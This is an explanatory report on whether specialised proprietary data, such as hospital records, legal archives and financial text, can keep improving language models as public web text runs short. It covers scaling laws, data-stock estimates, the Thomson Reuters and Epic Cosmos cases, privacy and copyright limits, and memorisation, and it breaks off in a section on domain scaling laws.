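# Specialised Proprietary Data as a Source of Continued Scaling Returns for Language Models

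## What is the argument that specialised private data can sustain scaling?

Specialised proprietary data are records that an institution has built up through its work and that others cannot freely train on, such as a hospital's patient notes, a legal publisher's annotated case law or a bank's transactions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, have improved partly because their developers trained them on more and more text from the public web. The supply of new public text is limited, and one proposal is that training on private data can keep performance rising when little of that text is left.

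For years, developers have relied on scaling, the pattern in which a larger model trained on more data with more computing power improves by a roughly predictable amount. Whether private data can sustain scaling depends on the kind of improvement being considered.

### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and average about 0.8 words in English. In models of patient records, a token may be a coded piece of a medical event, such as a diagnosis or a test result. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it, by assigning a probability to each possible token.

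Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave it 1/2, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Researchers quote the average over a large body of text.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict tokens in a corpus that now contains trillions of them, mostly from web pages. A developer can then continue the same next-token task on new data. This stage, called continued pretraining or, in some sources, mid-training, is a natural place for a large specialised archive. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes the model's behaviour, using examples, people's preferences between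 answers, or rewards. Fine-tuning is a short late stage on a small dataset that the developer picks for a particular use. A hundred billion tokens of case law and a few thousand answers graded by lawyers are both "proprietary data", but developers use them at different stages and for different purposes.

A model can also use documents without being trained on them. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to read before it answers. A publisher can sell this kind of access to its archive without letting anyone train on it.

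Domain data come from one field, such as medicine or law, whoever holds them. Proprietary data are data that their holder controls. Plenty of domain data are public, including court opinions and the abstracts of medical papers, and plenty of proprietary data are not specialised, such as WhatsApp messages.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the final losses:

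L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Both penalties shrink slowly. With β at 0.28, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%, and halving the term takes nearly twelve times as much data. A larger model can only partly make up for a shortage of text, and vice versa. If D is fixed, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model.

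Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a computing budget fixes the product of the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given budget achieves the lowest loss when N and D grow in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier advice had been to put most of a larger budget into a larger model. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times the parameters and the same computing budget but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. After that, anyone who wanted to keep scaling needed much more text.

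In practice, developers often "overtrain" models, training them on well over 20 tokens per parameter, which uses up text faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for training loss on a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

### How much public text is left

The research group Epoch AI has made the most cited forecasts of when language models will run out of human text. In the first, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. The group pushed the date back in *Will we run out of data?*, where Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave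 an 80% chance that language models would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds roughly 510 trillion raw tokens, based on its size of about 250 billion pages and the amount of plain text on an average page. They judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without hurting performance, but that repeating this text can increase its effective size by up to five times. They then compared this stock with demand from the largest training sets, which had been growing about 2.4 times a year, while text on the web grows by 0% to 10% a year.

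The first date slipped because later work raised the estimate of how much usable text exists. The 2022 forecast had assumed that high-quality text was about half curated material, such as books and scientific papers. Later studies found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied it again by two to five. The 2024 figure could also change as people learn new ways to filter and reuse text.

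The estimate of 300 trillion tokens was still in circulation in 2026, when the technology site Silicon Canals repeated it along with the 2026–2032 window and sensibly read the forecast as one about "diminishing novelty". Public numbers suggest that the stock had not run out by the end of that year. Using all of it at the Chinchilla ratio would take a training run of about 5×10^28 operations, with a model of some 20 trillion parameters and 400 trillion tokens. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about a hundredth of that. Epoch estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, which would close the gap in just under three years. Growth may be slower from here, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is rising about 2.5 times a year, and at that pace closing the gap would take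 five years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, these rates imply that a training run would use the whole stock sometime between 2028 and 2030. Epoch estimates that fivefold overtraining would bring this forward to 2027. Leading laboratories mostly do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot say how close the largest ones are.

Still, there are signs of strain. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*). AI firms are buying books printed before 2022, in lots of a thousand to a million, because they contain no machine-written text (Toohey, 2026, *AI companies are buying up old books*).

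General models, which developers train on broad data for any use, still kept improving through 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More web text cannot fully explain these gains, because OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than its previous model, as the AI news site Transformer reported.

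One large source of gains was reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Another source is synthetic data, which is text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues considered it one of the most promising ways around the shortage. It had worked well where a program can verify the output, as in mathematics, code and games. Evidence from other areas was mixed, and repeated training on model output can make later output more uniform and less realistic.

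Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that having a model paraphrase a corpus worked better than repeating it for small models with little data, while repetition worked better for larger models with more data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that growing the model while the data stay fixed could provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

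Private data therefore have competitors. It is not enough for their advocates to show that the web is finite.

### A larger pool

Someone who says that private data will sustain scaling may be making any of three claims. The pool claim is that private data enlarge the pool of text for general models. The field claim is narrower, that data from a field keep lowering the loss on text from that field. The holder claim is a commercial one, that whoever controls such data can build a better model for the field than the general laboratories can. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

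The pool claim usually comes up in discussions of AI "running out of data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's remark that human training data were exhausted and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's phrase "peak data". It argues that this view is mistaken, since nearly all models so far have learned from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text, and that messaging applications hold about as many.

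Yet even that much text, added to the indexed web, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand multiplies every year. They doubted that developers would get even this. Training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote them, the average quality is probably lower than the web's, and the text is divided among rival companies. Most of it is also chat, and specialised archives, such as those in medicine or law, are far smaller.

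How little volume can do is easy to work out for a real case. Thomson Reuters, the company that owns the legal database Westlaw, launched its own language model, called Thomson, in 2026. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, the company and its partner DatologyAI put together 200 billion tokens for mid-training. Suppose a developer added that many tokens to a pretraining set of 15 trillion, the size that Meta used for Llama 3, and suppose they were ordinary tokens, more of the same mixture. The new data term is the old one multiplied by

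(15 / 15.2)^0.28 ≈ 0.996

so it falls by about 0.4%, from 0.0840 to 0.0837. For a model of 70 billion parameters, whose total loss by the formula is about 1.86, the gain is 0.0003. Even this is generous to the archive. Only about a third of the 200 billion tokens were the company's own documents, and the rest were synthetic examples and general material. That third alone would take about 0.12% off the data term.

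The calculation extrapolates far beyond the runs Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula, the longest of which used about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse the more computing power those runs use relative to the fitted ones. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact exponent, though. With β at 0.5, the fastest rate that the theory behind the formula allows, the cut would still be under 0.7%. Adding 1.3% more tokens does very little if they are like the old ones, so the case for specialised data has to rest on what the new tokens contain.

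### Lower loss within a field

The formula counts tokens (D) regardless of their content, and it predicts the effect of adding more text of the same kind. The predicted gain can be larger when loss is measured on legal text alone. Suppose that 1% of the 15 trillion tokens are legal, that the model learns law only from those tokens, and that the same exponent applies. Adding 200 billion legal tokens would then more than double the supply and reduce the data term for law by about 21%. This certainly overstates the gain, because a model also learns a good deal about legal English from other English text, and only experiments that fit scaling laws to domain data can give the true rate. But the example shows how a dataset that is negligible next to a general model's training data can be a large addition to the data for one field.

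Hoffmann and colleagues mainly used mixed text, but when they repeated part of their analysis on a web corpus alone and on computer code alone, they found much the same optimal balance between model size and data. Nothing in these original experiments suggests that scaling is specific to mixed text.

A stronger reason to care about content is that some knowledge is hardly on the web at all. Will Depue's essay *A Stargate for Data* describes the internet as a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI, because it supplied decades of writing that happened to be in the right form and cost almost nothing. Depue argues that the internet leaves out most of how organisations actually work, from undocumented procedures to the know-how in people's heads. The arithmetic above does not weaken this part of the argument. Nor does most progress in data efficiency, which can help a model learn much more from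 a few examples but cannot supply examples that are missing.

Depue adds that leading models would surely be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if they had the same coverage in training. This is a guess, and models may be better at programming for another reason. A computer can test whether a program works by running it, which makes code ideal for reinforcement learning, but it can't test a legal opinion that way. If models are better at programming because the answers are easier to check, more documents will close only part of the gap.

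A small gain may still be worth paying for. Depue gives the example of a dataset that improves a system by one percentage point. This is usually hard to justify, but easy when it takes the system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. The value of the next dataset can therefore rise even as the loss curve flattens, so loss alone is not enough to judge whether specialised data can sustain scaling, and evidence from real tasks has to count for more.

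The field claim does not depend on who owns the data. If training on medical abstracts that anyone can download lowers a model's loss on medical text, that supports the field claim but is not evidence for or against the other two. Many of the studies that people cite in favour of proprietary data used public corpora like these.

### The holder's advantage

Thomson Reuters makes the purest version of the holder claim. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026), who leads the team behind the model, argues that strong general capability will be abundant and that anyone can start from a freely available model. On this account, the constraint is not computing power but the archive and the experts who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one, and "those have never been concentrated in the frontier laboratories". Kardos-Nyheim contrasts this with the prevailing view in 2022 and 2023,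 which was that general models would take over professional work as they improved, so a small company should build on top of them and wait.

The experts matter as much as the archive here. Lawyers spent months writing out what a correct answer to a hard research question must contain, and thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. The company paid people to produce this new data, and a general laboratory with enough money could hire lawyers too. But it would have more difficulty getting the company's 175 years of material in law, news, tax and accounting.

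The holder claim is true only if three conditions hold. The data must teach something that public text does not. General laboratories must be unable to buy it or to make up for it with larger models. And training on the archive must work better than letting a general model read it through retrieval. This last condition is hard to meet, since Hoffmann and colleagues note that one retrieval system had the effect of roughly ten times as much training data. The Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* reports that the company sees its early results as evidence against the assumption that the best general models only need access to the right content.

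The pool claim and the holder claim also conflict. If Thomson Reuters sold its archive to every general laboratory, the pool would grow but the company's advantage would shrink. If it refuses, its advantage may last but the pool won't grow. Depue expects the laboratories to gain the advantage by licensing private datasets or creating new ones, and "data as a moat" in the essay refers to the laboratories' advantage. Depue says focused data collection already accounts for much of OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. A reader who replied to the essay argues instead that holders will gain bargaining power as such data become scarcer, and that most large companies will insist that a laboratory keep nothing it sees. The reader adds that some publishers who sold training rights in 2023 and 2024 have come to regret the price, and proposes that models learn on the job inside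 the owner's systems and send nothing back to the laboratory, which would help the holder but not enlarge the pool.

### Who makes the argument

All three advocates have a stake in the subject or a view about where the money will go. Depue's interest is the least direct. Depue sells no product in the essay, but estimates that spending on data from outside vendors is about $7 billion a year, predicts that it will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, and recommends the data-labelling industry as a bet on the future of AI. The vendors would be the first to gain if laboratories took the advice.

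Thomson Reuters makes money from content that professionals pay to consult. If a general model with retrieval is good enough, that content becomes one more source for another company's product. Training a model on the content would give Thomson Reuters a product of its own if the result is better. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson LLM* lists control over performance, cost and deployment among the reasons for building the model, and the company's marketing refers to content "no general-purpose model can touch".

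The company has so far used less than a tenth of its content in continued pretraining, and Kardos-Nyheim attributes the areas where the model still trails to the content not yet used. That may be right, but the same explanation would fit any shortfall until the company trains on the rest and reports the results.

DatologyAI sells a service that selects, cleans and supplements other companies' data for training. Its business depends on archives being valuable, but only after this kind of work. In a customer case study, DatologyAI describes turning Thomson Reuters' legal data into a set of 100 billion tokens for a model that had already seen 15 trillion, so mid-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The company presents that ratio as a selling point, and it can be one, since a large gain from so few tokens could only come from their content. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical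 Report* also names DatologyAI as a partner in the finished model. The best-known demonstration of the holder claim therefore comes from the archive's owner and a firm that sells archive preparation.

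## How much specialised data is there, and who may train on it?

Specialised archives are tiny compared with the public web, and their holders withhold many of them from the laboratories that build general models. Epoch AI's figure of 510 trillion raw tokens for Google's index is a convenient size comparison, since most estimates for institutional archives also count unfiltered text.

### Archives and the web on one scale

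Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records for many American hospitals, pools those records in a database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems and 16.3 billion encounters (visits, admissions and the like). Six months later the number of encounters was 18.3 billion, according to the hospital group Advocate Health (2026) when it adopted Cosmos.

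Waxler and colleagues trained their models on 151 billion tokens from 8.5 billion encounters with 118 million patients. That is about 18 tokens per encounter and 1,300 per patient. At the same rate, all 18.3 billion encounters in Cosmos would make about 325 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the indexed web. This comparison somewhat understates how much information Cosmos holds, because one of its tokens may stand for a test result that a doctor would need a sentence to describe. But even if each token were worth ten ordinary ones, Cosmos would still be less than 1% of the web.

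The Thomson Reuters archive is larger. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) puts it at "several trillion tokens", based on an interview with the company's technology chief. This is consistent with the company's own account. If the roughly 67 billion tokens of its documents in the mid-training mixture were less than a tenth of the archive, the archive exceeds 670 billion tokens.

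*BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure for finance, a corpus of 363 billion tokens used to help train a model for the data company Bloomberg. About 298 billion of those tokens came from financial web pages and only about 5 billion were Bloomberg's own writing, although the corpus is often cited as a success for proprietary data. A bank's transaction records would be proprietary, but banks do not publish how many tokens those records contain.

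Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives rough estimates for much of the rest, based on figures such as the number of emails sent per day and the average length of a court filing. Many of these estimates could be off by a factor of two or more. The table lists them alongside the others, with the Thomson Reuters archive counted as 3 trillion tokens.

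| Collection | Tokens | Compared with the indexed web | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | 2.4 times | Mail providers and account holders |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | 1.3 times | Messaging companies and users |
| Private computer code | 20 trillion | 4% | The companies that wrote it |
| Thomson Reuters archive | about 3 trillion | 0.6% | Thomson Reuters; customers can read it |
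| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion | 0.5% | Anyone, for a fee per page |
| Academic articles | 1 trillion | 0.2% | Partly free, partly behind paywalls |
| BloombergGPT's financial corpus | 0.36 trillion | 0.07% | Mostly public pages; Bloomberg holds the collection |
| Patents | 0.2 trillion | 0.04% | Anyone |
| Cosmos training set | 0.15 trillion | 0.03% | Epic and contributing health systems |

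Private text is therefore several times larger than the indexed web, but nearly all of it is email and chat. The table rows below those two total about 27 trillion tokens, or 5% of the web, and most of that is code. The rest equals about 1.5% of the web, with some double counting because a legal publisher's archive also contains court documents.

Company documents are the hardest type of data to quantify. Educating Silicon separately estimates only one part of them, private code, at about 25 times the amount of public code. It has no separate estimate for contracts, reports and internal memos, though much of this material must pass through email.

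These archives look larger when compared with the data used in a single training run. According to Willison (2026), Inkling, an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Three trillion tokens would be a fifteenth of that.

Some specialised text is public but hard to collect. The US federal courts charge ten cents a page for their documents, so downloading all of them would cost around $1 billion by Educating Silicon's estimate. A free archive holds only about 1% of them. Germany's published court decisions total 50 billion tokens and are thought to be just 1% of all its decisions. Public court collections can also be quite small. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a set of Turkish legal models, used 3.5 billion tokens of decisions from Turkey's two highest appeal courts, compared with 9.6 billion tokens of academic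 theses.

Science has far more data than its articles contain. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that genomics alone would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. They left such data out of their estimate of the data stock because, as of 2024, nobody had shown that measurements like those from astronomy help a language model.

### Records of work and data made to order

All of these archives are by-products of other work. A nurse enters a blood pressure reading to treat a patient, and a bank logs a loan decision because it has to. The data keep accumulating at no extra cost, but they usually record what people decided and leave out why.

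Thomson Reuters has about 1,500 attorney-editors, who write the legal analysis that its customers pay for. Their published work is in the archive. Kardos-Nyheim argues that the decisions editors make between the first draft and the published article, such as narrowing a claim or rejecting an authority, are more valuable, but that people almost never write them down. The same applies to law firms. Their precedents circulate and their deals often become public, but much of their advantage is unwritten knowledge held by their lawyers.

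Laboratories can pay experts to write down their specialised knowledge, as Thomson Reuters paid its lawyers to do, often as difficult tasks with model answers. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At 0.8 words per token, that is only about a sixth of the indexed web. Because text is so expensive to commission in bulk, made-to-order data are mainly used for post-training.

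The market for them is nevertheless large. Depue's estimate of $7 billion a year is consistent with what is known about individual suppliers. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025 and said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Snorkel AI used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished datasets. Its revenue has grown 18-fold and investors value it at over $3.5 billion, according to Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

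Yao also describes how a team built such a dataset for a model that finds breast cancer patients with a particular tumour type. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for classifying records. Software applied the rules to most of the records, and the team refined the rules against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model was right 93% of the time. The rules let a few experts label many records, but the experts still needed the hospital's data.

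In finance, the laboratories have tried hiring former employees instead of buying firms' archives. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build the kinds of financial models that junior bankers produce. This threatens the holder claim, because employees take their know-how with them when they leave. They are supposed to leave the documents behind, although the two can be hard to separate. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real work from past jobs and told them to remove confidential material first.

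### Patient privacy and the rules of Cosmos

HIPAA, an American privacy law, restricts what hospitals may do with records that identify patients. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, or by having an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. The law also allows a partly de-identified form called a limited data set, which may keep dates and postcodes. Hospitals may share it only for certain purposes, such as research, and under a signed agreement.

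Under Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), hospitals send Epic a limited data set. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* states that hospitals remove patient identifiers before sending any data and that users see only fully de-identified records.

HIPAA does not limit who may have fully de-identified records, so contracts are the main barrier to the general laboratories using Cosmos. Access is open to the health systems that contribute data, Epic and its affiliates, and government bodies with a formal legal demand. Anyone else needs permission from both Epic and the Cosmos Governing Council, a 15-member body elected by the participating organisations. A consultant or vendor of a member hospital also needs the agreement of a majority of the member organisations.

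People with access work through Epic's portal and cannot download, copy or screenshot the data. Nobody may sell the data or access to them, or use them for research mainly for commercial gain. Contributors may do research that they fund themselves, but privately funded research needs Epic's approval and must aim mainly at improving care. The private funder may have to pay Epic, which passes part of the money on to the contributing organisations.

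George Washington University (2025) describes two levels of access for its researchers. Most can query summary figures. To work with the de-identified records, a researcher must have a specific project and experience in programming or database queries, and must complete an Epic course that ends in a project and an exam.

Epic has more freedom to use the data in Cosmos than any of its users, including the hospitals that generated them. Contributors give Epic and one another a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use their data for the agreed purposes, which include improving Epic's software and analytics. A hospital that leaves cannot take back what it has already shared. Epic was therefore able to train models on Cosmos, in work co-authored by researchers from Microsoft and Yale. Under these terms, Cosmos offers almost no support for the pool claim, since a general laboratory can't buy it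 at any price. However, Epic and the Council can change the terms, and the agreement allows for discussion of new tools and products.

### Professional secrecy

Lawyers face a stricter rule than hospitals in one respect. A law firm cannot freely use its files once it has deleted the names, because a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to a client's case. In 2024 the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put such information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A firm with 50 years of files would need consent from thousands of clients, some of whom no longer exist.

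This is one reason a legal publisher trained a model like Thomson before any law firm did. Publishers mostly hold text they wrote for sale or collected from courts. Banks are more like law firms, since they must keep their customers' accounts and payments secret, and their records of lending decisions consist largely of other people's financial information.

### Copyright and contract

A single page can contain both text that is free to use and text that is proprietary. US court opinions are in the public domain, but when Thomson Reuters publishes them on Westlaw, its editors add short summaries of the points of law, called headnotes, and the company claims copyright in those.

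Ross Intelligence, a small company that wanted to build a legal search tool, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained its tool on memos that another firm had written from Westlaw's headnotes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that this infringed copyright and was not fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying without permission. The ruling rested partly on Ross's plan to build a substitute for Westlaw, and Ross appealed.

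The Ross ruling did not concern a generative model, and a few months later a California judge reached a different conclusion in a case against Anthropic. The judge held that training on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Ross is the more encouraging precedent for the owner of a specialised archive, because a model trained on the archive would probably compete with it.

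Copyright matters less for data that owners keep private. An AI lab cannot argue fair use over loan files it has never seen, so contracts and secrecy protect a bank better than copyright protects a publisher.

Data holders may also lack the right to train on some of what they hold. Kardos-Nyheim lists checking the rights to the content among the first steps in preparing the Thomson Reuters archive, since a company may hold material that it has a licence only to publish. Hospitals that contribute to Cosmos must leave out third-party content they have no right to submit. *Mecellem Models* dropped documents whose licences were unclear, even though it used court decisions and other public text. An archive's size is therefore an upper limit on what its owner can train on.

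### Fear of strengthening a competitor

Some companies have the right to share their data but refuse to. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotech and energy to build superhuman AI for those fields, but that many companies are wary of trusting them with it. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026), citing that reporting, says that a major American financial services firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company each turned down a request for data because they worried it could help train a future competitor.

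The worry has some basis in biotech. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A drug company that gives Anthropic its failed experiments, which are valuable because nobody publishes them, might help a rival avoid the same mistakes. But the announcement also names six partners, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb. Some companies evidently think Anthropic's help is worth the risk, though a research partnership does not necessarily include the right to train on a partner's data.

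Three unnamed companies are too few to show how common refusal is, and a company that refuses may just be negotiating over price. Still, refusal fits the conflict between the pool claim and the holder claim, because a bank that sold its fraud records would be paid once, while every other bank that used the resulting model would benefit. PYMNTS also reports that the laboratories are looking for ways to acquire industry expertise without companies sharing their data directly, and hiring former bankers would be one way to do so.

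### Memorisation

A data holder might be willing to let a model learn from its records if the model kept only general patterns. But models also memorise, and can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A model can predict an unusual string, such as a phone number, only by storing it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the start of passages from their training data and checked whether they continued them exactly. A model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training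 set. The rate rose with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the data, and the length of the prompt.

Repetition is a problem for specialised archives because their owners tend to train on them several times to make up for their small size. The largest Cosmos model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens drawn from a set of 151 billion, an average of about eleven passes over each record.

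A model's limited capacity restricts how much it can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest Cosmos model has a billion parameters, so if the same figure holds for it, it could store 3.6 billion bits. Spread over 118 million patients, that is around 30 bits each, or roughly two diagnosis codes. At that capacity, the model cannot have memorised most of its records. But it could still have memorised some of them, and the record of a patient with a very rare disease is the most likely to be memorised because it is hard to predict from general patterns.

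De-identification does not remove this risk. Someone who already knows a few facts about a patient could give them to the model and see how it continues. Models of patient records are built to generate what is likely to come next in a medical history, so a leak can look the same as a good prediction. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for telling the two apart and results from a publicly available model of patient records. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more the model was likely to reveal. This is partly reassuring, because an attacker who needs a dozen dated test results to learn one more fact has probably seen the record already.

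Evidence from clinical text is also mixed. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small older model, on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' conditions from it with simple methods, but mostly failed. Current models are thousands of times larger, so this result may not hold for them.

### Training without handing over the data

The simplest way to keep control of data is to train in-house. Thomson Reuters took Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on its own content. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) reports that this took no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. A large publisher or bank can afford that, but most hospitals can't.

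An open model is a weaker starting point than a closed one. On the company's own benchmarks, Qwen3.5-397B averaged 73.0 before any of this training, against 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. Training on the holder's data must close this gap before it can produce a lead. Kardos-Nyheim cites analyses that put open models a few months behind closed ones. The holder also has no say over what went into the open model.

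Customisation services offer a middle option. For about $100,000 a year, Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers partly trained versions of Amazon's models and the computing infrastructure to continue training them on their own data. Lorica reports that Reddit used the service to build a model for moderating posts, and that Reddit says it now misses fewer threats. Customers must send their data to the provider's servers, so they rely on a contract instead of physical control. The quality of the result is also limited by the models that the provider is willing to make available for further training.

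Federated training lets several data holders train a joint model without pooling their records. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A central server averages the changes and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) used this method with 20 hospitals to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of how well predictions separate patients by outcome, the joint model scored on average 16% higher than models trained by single hospitals. However, it was a small model for a single task, and constantly exchanging weights is slow and expensive for large language models.

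FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids most of that exchange. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) had each data owner train a separate module alongside a shared public model, then joined the modules into one system. Owners can later withdraw their modules. The combined model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone, and it also beat a similar model trained on all the data together with the same computing power. However, the researchers assembled the "private" sets themselves as stand-ins, and real archives are messier and may overlap less with public text.

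None of these methods prevents memorisation. A module trained inside a hospital can still repeat a patient's record once the hospital shares the module. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise to each update, which mathematically bounds what the finished model can reveal about one example. Google used it to train a billion-parameter model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A loss that large would make it hard for a hospital to beat current general models with its own data.

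## How fast does a model improve as data from a field are added?

The Chinchilla formula counts tokens regardless of their content, so a legal publisher cannot use it to estimate how much another billion tokens of case law would help a model with law. Researchers estimate such gains by fitting scaling laws to single fields. They train small models on varying amounts of domain data, mixed with general text in varying proportions, and measure loss on held-out text from the same field. They then fit a curve to the results and test it on larger runs.

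The main studies of how models improve as data from a field are added use public corpora. Their results are relevant to whether such data improve a model in that field, but they offer no direct evidence about private archives.

### The D-CPT Law

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a law for continued pretraining in one field. They started from three general models in the Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, and trained them further on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music or medicine. For each field they tried nine mixtures, from all general text to all domain text, and recorded the loss every 1,000 steps until the models had read 26 billion tokens. They settled on this formula:

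L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/r′^γ, where r′ = r + ε

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in continued pretraining (including general text), and r is the share of those tokens that comes from the field. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for each field.

The terms E and A/N^α mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula. C/r′^γ is a penalty for giving the field a small share of the mixture. The constant ε, usually about 0.1, keeps this term finite when the share is zero. B·r^η/D^β is a penalty for limited training that shrinks as D grows.

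The factor r^η in the numerator of that last fraction makes the penalty grow with the share of domain text. It is there because extra tokens should help more when more of them come from the field, and a larger term shrinks by more as tokens are added. The fit also requires C to be large enough that a higher share still lowers the loss overall. Once r is fixed, the expression reduces to the Chinchilla formula with different constants.

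The curve fits well as measured by R², which is 1 when a formula accounts for all the variation in the measurements and 0 when it does no better than their average. On domain text, R² averaged 0.98 over the six fields, from 0.96 for medicine to 0.99 for chemistry. The medical text was in Chinese and the rest in English, which may explain the weaker fit for medicine, but Que and colleagues did not look into it.

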